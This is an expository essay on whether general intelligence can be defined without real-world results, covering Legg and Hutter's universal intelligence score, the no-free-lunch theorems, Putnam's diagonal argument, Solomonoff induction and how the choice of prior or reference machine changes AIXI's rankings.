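# Defining general intelligence without real-world trial and error

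## What an independent definition of intelligence would have to do

Intelligence is the usual name for the abilities that let a mind learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, biologists have tried to compare it across species, and computer scientists have spent some seventy years trying to build it into machines. These fields still have no agreed definition of it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys existing definitions and proposes a new one, but starts from the admission that "nobody really knows what intelligence is".

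People still rank minds by intelligence, and their evidence is always some performance. Legg and Hutter's everyday examples are a friend who gets an A in calculus and a cat that has learnt to hide at the word "vet". Formal tests also rely on performance. The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, set children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and compared each child with others of the same age. Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), pointed out that if a large group takes one such test and then a different one, the differences among its members come out roughly the same. So something fairly stable lies behind the scores, but psychologists can study it only through more scores. Legg and Hutter allow that a mind with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but add that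 its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

Among people this causes limited trouble, because they have much the same senses and face roughly the same problems. Machines differ from people, and from each other, in both their senses and their problems, so the choice of which performance to measure starts to decide the ranking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, and only the family based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on psychological testing, levels of capability and speed of learning did not, and definitions based on economic value could not settle the matter without evidence of machines replacing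 workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, since each family measures a different thing.

A *self-sufficient* definition would end such disputes by determining which of two systems is more intelligent without relying on real-world results or on tasks that people chose.

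### Where the words came from

The vocabulary of machine intelligence developed without an independent definition of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that the term "artificial intelligence" caught on quickly with no formal definition. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the same famous passage, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only machine design.

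The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future wars by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, whether or not they are conscious. The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and asked friends for a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and acknowledges that both "general" and "intelligence" are flawed, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea what intelligence means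 outside abstract mathematics. AGI now means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though the exact wording is still disputed.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which outdo any individual at some tasks but cannot, for instance, hold a conversation in real time. The definition that became standard comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* gives it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording replaces "smarter", the notion that needs defining, with performance in domains that interest humans. *From AGI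 to ASI* (2026) follows the same pattern with deliberately coarse descriptions, placing AGI at about the level of the median human and superintelligence far above it across virtually all tasks of human interest.

### Environments, rewards and priors

Attempts to do better often start with an *agent*, the system whose intelligence is in question, and an *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated world or the physical world. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good its present situation is. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. A trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog in words, so they give it treats for the right behaviour and the dog has to work out what they want.

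The worked example is a game in which a player guesses whether a toss of two 50-cent coins will show no heads, one or two. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. Biased coins can change the best guess. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the probability of two heads is p² and the probability of exactly one is 2p(1 − p), so "two" becomes a better guess than "one" when p exceeds two thirds.

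The player does not know p and must start with a *prior*, the set of weights a reasoner gives to possible worlds before seeing any evidence. Suppose the coins are either fair or land heads 80% of the time, and two heads come up every round. Fair coins do this with probability 0.25 and the biased ones with probability 0.64, so after each round the player multiplies the weight on each world by the matching number. A player who began at nine to one in favour of fair coins switches to guessing "two" after three rounds. One who began at 99 to one switches after five, and one who gave the two worlds equal weight guesses "two" from the start. All three reason correctly, and which of them earns most depends on the coins. A weight of zero is worse than any of these, because no evidence can ever raise it. Good, a disbeliever, gave God's existence a small positive probability for that reason, according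 to Gizmodo.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) likens benchmarks to student exams, which have similar limits. David Rein, who tests AI systems at a research nonprofit, told the magazine that benchmark scores are reasonably informative for comparing models but reveal little about what the models can do in the real world.

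### Five requirements

Several researchers have listed what a good definition of intelligence needs. Legg and Hutter name twelve properties. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) names three: feasibility, internal consistency and openness to assessment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes four from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, as *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) had done before: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap held that when scientists replace an everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement is never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. For example, zoologists gave up part of the everyday meaning of "fish" when they excluded whales, and gained a better concept. But the replacement still has to resemble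 the everyday concept to some degree. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a system takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but measures something else.

For a self-sufficient definition, the lists come down to five requirements.

An independent definition of intelligence would have to allow a comparison between any two systems. Legg and Hutter want one measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. Chen adds that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether the comparison is between two people, two programs, or a person and a program. This is hard to achieve even among animals. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a tester who uses only pictures will underrate them. Legg and Hutter would accept either a single number or a list of numbers, but a list can't rank two systems if each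 scores higher on part of it.

An independent definition of intelligence would have to cover all kinds of task. Legg and Hutter imagine a machine made of separate programs for completing number sequences, spotting patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies. It could earn a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at everything else. IQ tests work on people because no person's abilities are limited to the test's tasks in this way.

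The easiest mistake in defining intelligence is circularity. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but Legg and Hutter complain that this only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". Boring's formula, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, is more tightly circular, because whoever writes the test decides what intelligence means and no test can be wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues find discussions of general intelligence circular too, because people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Physicists escaped a similar problem with temperature, and could then judge a thermometer wrong. In Carnap's example, which Chen repeats, they explained temperature through the motion of molecules, which tied it to the rest of physics.

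Intelligence has no comparable theory behind it, and humans are the only clear case from which to build one. To avoid simply defining general intelligence as human intelligence, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes keeping a property only if a system without it would fail to be generally intelligent across some substantial class of domains. This test is sensible, but applying it already requires a working definition of general intelligence.

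It must also be possible, at least in principle, to measure intelligence under the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues are strict about this, writing that a definition nobody can measure "is not really much of a definition at all". Legg and Hutter separate a definition of intelligence from a test of it, and they have reason to, since their own definition contains a quantity that no computer can calculate exactly, though they suggest computable substitutes. The more lenient standard seems fair. Some procedure, however slow or expensive, should bear on the ranking, because otherwise two people could disagree about which system is more intelligent without disagreeing about any fact.

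Finally, the scale has to continue above the human level. An IQ score is a position within a group of people, with the average set at 100, and it has no clear meaning for a machine that far outperforms everyone in the group. Legg and Hutter therefore ask for an absolute measure. A test made up only of tasks with a ceiling also could not separate a bright adult from anything brighter. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, notes that a superintelligence cannot beat a human at tic-tac-toe, because sound play by both sides always ends in a draw and plenty of people already play soundly.

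### Four ways to depend on the actual world

Definitions that meet most of these requirements usually do so with help from the actual world, and the help comes in four forms.

A definition of intelligence can rest on an assumption about which worlds are likely. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Writing down this definition requires no observations, but the weights are still a prior, and the prior can change how agents rank. In the example of the three coin players, the cautious players come out ahead when most coins are fair, and the order reverses when most are biased.

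A definition of intelligence can also depend on the real world through data collected from it. For example, a researcher can score systems by how well they compress a text, which amounts to how well they predict it. The Hutter Prize, a compression contest, began with a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. Such a text reflects how people chose to describe this world. Legg and Hutter concede that a young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, but that this knowledge would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia.

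Often a definition depends on tasks or a yardstick that people choose. W. D. Smith proposed a partly formal test in which researchers would add problems they thought up to a common pool, but Legg and Hutter objected that this leaves open what the test should contain. Using humans as the yardstick also involves choices. Aguilera Briones finds at least three in "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

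The last item is results obtained by acting, such as money earned, discoveries made or offspring raised. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Even people who try to leave results out are tempted to include them. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition based on how a system operates rather than what it achieves. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, replied that task success should play a slightly larger role, because that is closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

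A definition of intelligence is not independent if it relies on chosen tasks or on results obtained by acting. The same is true, a little less obviously, if it relies on collected data, because a correct prediction of what people wrote is a result in the actual world. Priors are harder to judge. Anyone can state a prior without citing any facts, but people asked to defend one against a rival tend to point to what the world has been like so far.

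Some philosophers would say that the search for an independent definition is misguided. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as a "thick evaluation" of behaviour in context rather than an intrinsic property of a system. A thick evaluation both describes and appraises, as calling someone "brave" does. On that view, a definition that never mentions context loses part of the word's meaning. Carnap would probably reply that science may replace such a word with something narrower if the replacement proves useful. Whether intelligence has a useful replacement has to be judged candidate by candidate.

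### Defining without results, learning without experiments

Whether anyone can define intelligence without reference to results is a separate question from whether an intelligent system can do without experiments, but people often confuse the two. They reason that if intelligence is something inside the machine, a machine with enough of it could work everything out by thinking.

A chess program can become very strong by playing itself, without a single experiment in the real world. Its programmers give it the rules. It plays an enormous number of games and, after each one, adjusts its choice of moves according to which side won. In form this is *trial and error*, which means learning by acting, seeing what happens and correcting, as opposed to reasoning from what one already knows. But the games need no outside opponent and no facts about the world beyond the rules, and the rules already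 determine where every sequence of moves leads. The programmers still find out that the program is strong from its results in games against other programs or grandmasters.

Chess strength can even be defined without reference to opponents. With perfect play from both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so one could grade a program by how often its moves make that result worse for it. The calculation for the whole game is far too large to carry out, but the grade is well defined because the rules describe the game completely. Nobody has the complete rules of the real world, so a definition of intelligence there needs something to replace them.

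A definition could also leave out results, yet the systems that ranked highest under it might still have to experiment all the time. Reasoning alone will not reveal whether a particular pair of coins is fair. In Legg and Hutter's game, watching is enough, because the player sees the coins whatever the guess. But Legg and Hutter insist that success in the real world takes more than "an insightful spectator", and a small change to their game shows why. If the player sees the coins only after a right guess, someone who always guesses "one" will never learn whether the misses were two heads or two tails, however clever they are and however long they play.

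## Why no learner succeeds in every possible world

Even a player who sees every toss faces a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume described in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from past experience to that expectation. It seems to need an extra premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma about that premise. Pure reasoning can't establish it, because pure reasoning only proves what can't be denied without contradiction, and "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes it. Hume didn't conclude that people should give up such expectations.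 He attributed them to habit, and thought this instinct might even go wrong less often than deliberate reasoning.

The first half of the dilemma matters most for defining intelligence. If a good method of learning could fail without contradiction, it does fail in some possible world. A self-sufficient definition can't exclude that world just because it isn't ours.

### Eight small worlds

Suppose a world is a sequence of three bits, so there are eight possible worlds. A learner sees the first two bits and guesses the third. One learner, the repeater, guesses that the third bit matches the second. Another, the contrarian, guesses that it doesn't.

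| World | Repeater | Contrarian | Even weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 010 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 101 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Each of them is right in four of the eight worlds, and so is every other learner. There are sixteen possible learners, because a learner must have a guess for each of the four pairs it might see. Two worlds begin with each pair, and any guess is right in one of them and wrong in the other.

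With the uneven weights, the repeater is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the contrarian with probability 1/3. If the two heavy weights move to 010 and 101, the two probabilities swap, although the learners haven't changed.

Ranking the sixteen learners requires weighting the worlds. Without weights, one learner could count as better than another if it were right wherever the other is right and in at least one more world, but no learner meets this standard because all sixteen succeed in the same number of worlds. The weights must also favour some continuations over others. If the two worlds that share a beginning always have equal weight, all sixteen learners tie, even when some beginnings are far more likely than others.

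### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved the general version of this tie for programs that learn to label things from examples, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) restates the result using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each bowl is tasty or not. The learner tastes some bowls and then has to predict which of the other kinds are tasty.

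Let p(x) be the probability that a bowl of kind x is tasty. A possible world is a choice of p(x) for every kind. Suppose all possible worlds are weighted evenly, so that each p(x) is drawn uniformly and independently from between 0 and 1. Wolpert's theorem is that every learner then has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the kinds missing from its sample. This holds for any finite or countable number of kinds, however often each kind turns up, and for any sample that leaves some kinds out.

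If a kind x is missing from the sample, the sample contains information only about other kinds. Since p(x) is independent of those, it is still spread evenly after the tasting. A learner that guesses "tasty" errs with probability 1 − p(x), and one that guesses "not tasty" errs with probability p(x). Both probabilities average 1/2. This holds for every missing kind and every sample, so the overall average is also 1/2.

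The tie depends on two conditions. The score must count only untasted kinds, since otherwise a learner could gain by remembering, and it must mark each answer as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that the tie breaks under other penalties, such as squared error. In the three-bit example, a learner that always answers "one half" has a squared error of 1/4 in every world, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 1/2.

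Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts it best. If every possible world is given equal weight, always choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well on average.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a companion result for search, in which a program looks for, say, the lowest value of an unknown function by trying one input at a time without repeats. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains the result with a formula. The probability that algorithm A reaches score s is the sum, over all problems f, of P(s given f and A) × P(f). The algorithm affects only the first factor and the world only the second, so performance depends on how well the algorithm suits the problems that are likely to occur. When P(f) is the same for every f, all algorithms have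 the same probability of reaching any given score, even one that moves toward higher values when the goal is to find the lowest.

All search algorithms can perform equally well on average even when the possible functions don't include every conceivable one. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely functions, this happens if and only if the set stays the same however the values are shuffled among the inputs. They add that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition. In route planning, for instance, similar routes have similar lengths because they share roads, and shuffling the lengths would destroy that pattern.

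### Are even weights neutral?

Giving every possible world equal weight is a strong assumption, even though it looks like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called the evenly weighted universe one "in which learning is impossible". They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who considered infinite sequences of bits. There, equal weights give probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can generate and in which half the bits are ones, so someone who starts from these weights is certain in advance that the world has no pattern to find.

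In the 1996 paper, Wolpert defended the even weighting as the average case, because for every set of weights that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only shifts the question to why anyone should weight the sets of weights evenly. They also see no reason to accept that learning problems arise according to any objective probabilities. By 2020 Wolpert was describing the even weighting as a tool for proving things, not as a belief to recommend. Wolpert still holds that people who prefer an algorithm have to argue for weights that favour it. Wolpert had written earlier, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who fits a rule to data and trusts it on new cases is assuming something about the physical universe.

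A weaker theorem avoids this dispute because it uses no weights. For any learner, meaning a fixed procedure that turns data into conclusions, there is a world where it does badly and another learner does well. One such world has labels that follow a fixed rule the first learner fails to pick up from its sample. A program that always outputs that rule does well there, though it may be useless everywhere else. So no learner succeeds in every world where success is possible.

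### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer program can be a universal learner, even if we ignore worlds with no rule behind them and require only that it eventually predict every sequence some program could generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, in an argument against Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of induction.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short form of the proof. For any program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for each possible next bit, a computer can generate a sequence by running the program at every step and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The program never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance, yet a second program that generates the same sequence predicts it perfectly.

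The repeater and the contrarian from the three-bit example each predict, without a mistake, the sequence built against the other. Starting from 0, the sequence built against the repeater is 010101…, and the sequence built against the contrarian is 0000….

Any machine that runs as a program has a sequence it predicts badly, however intelligent it is. It is less clear how much this matters. For a strong predictor, the obvious way to produce that sequence is to run the predictor and make each of its answers wrong, so a world that does this seems to need a copy of the predictor or something equivalent. Such worlds are probably rare, but calling them improbable again requires assigning weights to worlds.

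A learner that doesn't have to be a program can do better. Sterkenburg lists all the computable probability rules for sequences, gives each rule i a positive weight w(i) so that the weights add up to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted mixture, shifting weight towards rules that predict well. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The mixture gives any sequence at least w(i) times the probability that rule i gives it, so its total penalty exceeds rule i's by at most −log w(i), however long the sequence. For a rule with weight 1/8, the gap is at most three bits.

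But no program can compute this mixture, since no program can list exactly the computable rules. In 1964 the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff found a way around part of this problem, and his successors made it rigorous. They widened the list to include rules that a program can approximate from below without ever knowing how close it is. A mixture of these rules is itself on the list, but it still does not escape Putnam's argument, because each prediction is a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below, and Sterkenburg proves that a program cannot approximate the ratio even from below.

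Anyone who used the method would also have to stop approximating and commit to a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a program and Putnam's proof applies to it. Sterkenburg thinks there is no universal method of prediction, and that seems right, though some people might still call Solomonoff's method the best available compromise.

### Replies

The most popular reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that the actual world has structure. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs something in a fixed programming language. Most long sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has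 a program more than ten bits shorter than it is. Weighting all sequences equally therefore puts almost all the weight on noise. Goldblum and colleagues argue that such noise is very rare among the problems people care about, and that neural networks favour the kind of structure those problems have.

This is probably why the theorems cause engineers so little trouble. The reply is also stronger than the remark that the world isn't random, which, as Wolpert points out, favours no particular algorithm. Goldblum and colleagues specify which problems get more weight. But people believe that real problems are compressible because the ones they have met so far were, so the second half of Hume's dilemma applies. Although the reply describes our world convincingly, a self-sufficient definition can't use it because it relies on past experience.

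Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead start from the fact that many learning methods need two inputs, the data and a *model*, which can be a list of candidate rules. One standard method picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is about 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 2.6 for a million. The bound holds in any world, provided the examples come independently from one fixed source. Picking the rule with the most mistakes gives an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's. So relative to a given list, picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is better than picking the one with the most.

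This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. If every possible world gets equal weight and there are far more kinds of thing than examples, the best and worst rules on the list are both expected to be wrong about half the time, so choosing the best one gains nothing. Wolpert is still suspicious of such guarantees because they hold the world fixed and average over the data it might have produced. A learner has only one set of data and doesn't know which world it is in.

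Comparing minds raises a more basic difficulty, because somebody has to supply the list. A mind that draws up its own list is, taken as a whole, a fixed procedure from data to conclusions, so the weaker theorem covers it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that asking what justifies the model leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also admit that nobody can cleanly separate the method from the model in deep learning, where the training procedure itself steers a huge network towards simple solutions.

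Schurz's own answer to Hume, *meta-induction*, comes closest to a ranking without weights on worlds. A meta-inductivist tracks how well every available method has predicted so far and favors those with the best records. As Sterkenburg notes, the mathematics comes from the study of prediction with expert advice, which also produced the penalty bound for mixtures. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on softened versions of the repeater and the contrarian, each of which puts 90% on its guess. On every possible sequence, the mixture's total penalty is at most one bit more than that of whichever method turns out better. This is an advantage over either method alone, and it requires no assumption about the world. Sterkenburg compares this approach to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds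 if any method does.

The guarantee depends on the pool, so if every method in it is bad, the mixture is bad too. Someone has to choose which methods go into a finite pool. An infinite pool requires a choice of weights, because infinitely many positive weights that add up to at most 1 cannot all be equal. The guarantee is then very loose for methods with tiny weights. If the methods output probabilities, the weights are in effect a prior over worlds, since each method corresponds to a probability rule for sequences. If the pool contains every computable method, the mixture is not computable, by Putnam's argument.

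### AGI relative to a range of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies similar reasoning to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On this account, a system counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring and a budget of resources such as computing and time. Given these, it must satisfy nine axioms, which require it, for example, to succeed on most tasks, benefit from earlier ones and judge its own chances of success accurately.

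The central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution over tasks and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a system that scores higher on one task than on another, sets the pass mark between the two scores, and puts all the probability first on one task and then on the other. This shows that the verdict can depend on the distribution, at least for the axioms that amount to a pass mark. But a single task is not a test of generality, and the proof leaves open whether two broad, sensible distributions would give different verdicts on a strong system.

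Some of the other results are weaker than Majumdar's summary suggests. According to the abstract, arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy AGI, but the theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the axioms tolerate. If a system may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none, more than 5% of the probability has to move to tasks it would fail. The proof of a theorem against universal robustness works only when the axiom tolerates no failures.

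Majumdar also concludes that no program, including the system itself, can reliably certify that a system is AGI, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certificates make no sense. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property. But Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. If the set of tasks is finite, a tester could run the system on every task. The conclusion might hold for some infinite families of tasks, but this proof doesn't establish it.

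Over a finite family of tasks, a system's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task, so doing well under every distribution means doing well on every task. Ranking systems by their worst task would avoid the need for a distribution, but Majumdar rejects this because adding one hard task to the family could then decide the whole ranking. That is a fair reason, though generality is relative to a distribution only if we accept it. If generality is a score averaged over tasks, the ranking depends on the weights, as in the three-bit example.

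Majumdar doesn't show that all distributions over worlds are equally justified. If someone could defend one set of weights over all others without appealing to the actual world, learners could still be ranked without relying on it. The best-known attempt gives more weight to simpler worlds.

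## Intelligence as average success across all computable worlds

Legg and Hutter surveyed about seventy definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, and decided that one sentence captured most of what the definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then replaced each phrase with a mathematical counterpart to get the *universal intelligence score*.

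### The formula

For an agent π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments that involve chance. A world of fair coin tosses belongs to E because a very short program can state that heads and tails each have probability one half, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter left out worlds that no program can describe, because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one. They add that every law of standard physics fits inside E, and that if physicists found a process no computer could simulate, someone could probably build a new definition on a new model of computation. The choice of environments therefore depends a little on what physicists have found about the real world.

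V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents does better can depend on how patient we are. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at round 640. Legg and Hutter didn't want an adjustable patience setting in their definition, so they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The way each environment spreads its rewards over time then determines how much early rewards matter.

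K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language for which the programs are written. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so one with a 2-bit shortest description gets 1/4, and each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 because no complete program may be the beginning of another.

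Legg and Hutter present the weighting as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. They argue that intelligence tests already reward it. A test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives those numbers for k from 1 to 4 and 58 for k = 5, but the examiner wants 10, which the simpler formula 2k gives.

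Another of their examples shows why they average over worlds. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and one who answers "no" doesn't. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", and the questioner then pulls out a gun and shoots the player. Someone who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. The sensible player was more intelligent but less successful, and averaging over many worlds keeps such accidents from deciding the ranking.

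### Solomonoff's prior

The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. *Solomonoff's prior* assigns a probability to every sequence before any data arrive. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then running it on the reference machine. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x, or

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Coin tosses produce any particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts, and any particular 100-bit program almost never. Sequences with short programs therefore get most of the probability. The shortest program contributes the largest term, 2^(−K), and this is the term that Legg and Hutter use for environments.

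Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit by comparing the probabilities of the two continuations. Its strength is a guarantee like the one for weighted mixtures of prediction rules. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states that the method's total penalty exceeds that of any rival machine by less than the length of the program that makes the reference machine imitate the rival.

### From random guessing to AIXI

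Legg and Hutter check that the score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit any regularities in its environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats both. It can't discover that alternating between two actions brings more reward, so a program with a longer memory ranks higher, and one that also plans a step further ahead ranks higher still. In one of their test worlds, a short-sighted agent stays at the bottom of a playground slide and collects a small reward, while one that plans climbs for no reward in order to get sixteen times as much on the way down.

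AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest score by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI. It works like the player in the game with two coins, except that its list of possible worlds contains every computable environment and its starting weights are 2^(−K). After each round it updates the weights as the player does. It then works through every possible sequence of its own actions and the responses to them, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out this calculation as alternating maximums over actions and sums over responses.

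### Two agents on two machines

The formula leaves open which reference machine to use. To see why that matters, suppose there are only three environments.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.239, and agent B scores 0.5/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.203, so A is more intelligent. Machine 2 is a programming language in which the third environment has the short description and the first has the long one. On that machine B leads by about 0.320 to 0.052, although both agents earn the same rewards in every environment as before.

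Real programming languages differ in this way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that Lisp would favour environments with compact descriptions in terms of lists, while Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. An engineer who wanted a high score would work on whichever kind of environment the chosen machine favours.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such reversals have almost no limit. A *universal prior* gives every computable environment some positive weight. Shrinking all its weights by the same factor and adding the freed weight to one chosen environment produces another universal prior, equally valid under the definition.

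For instance, AIXI with some ordinary prior will take a particular first action. One can construct an environment that gives the maximum reward forever after any other first action, and no reward after that one. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight and the rest share the remaining 0.1% in their old proportions, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

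Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of prior can make the agent act badly, as well as distort the score. They take any policy that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a world that looks ordinary while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. They call a prior that puts a lot of weight on such a world *dogmatic*. In one version, AIXI puts about 91% of its weight on the punishing world, so it expects a reward of at most 0.09, out of a possible 1, from any departure. It will keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience never lowers the weight on the punishing world, because that world and the ordinary ones produce the same observations until the agent departs from the policy. In a task of predicting bits, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse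 than tossing a coin.

It follows that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the bottom of an ordinary scale, and that any program, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the top of some scale. For agents with a fixed lifetime of m rounds, there is even a machine on which all agents tie for first place. This machine reads the first m bits of every program as instructions to flip or keep each of the agent's actions. All such instructions have equal weight, so the agent's actions make no difference on average. This is much like the no-free-lunch tie, although every computable world still has positive weight.

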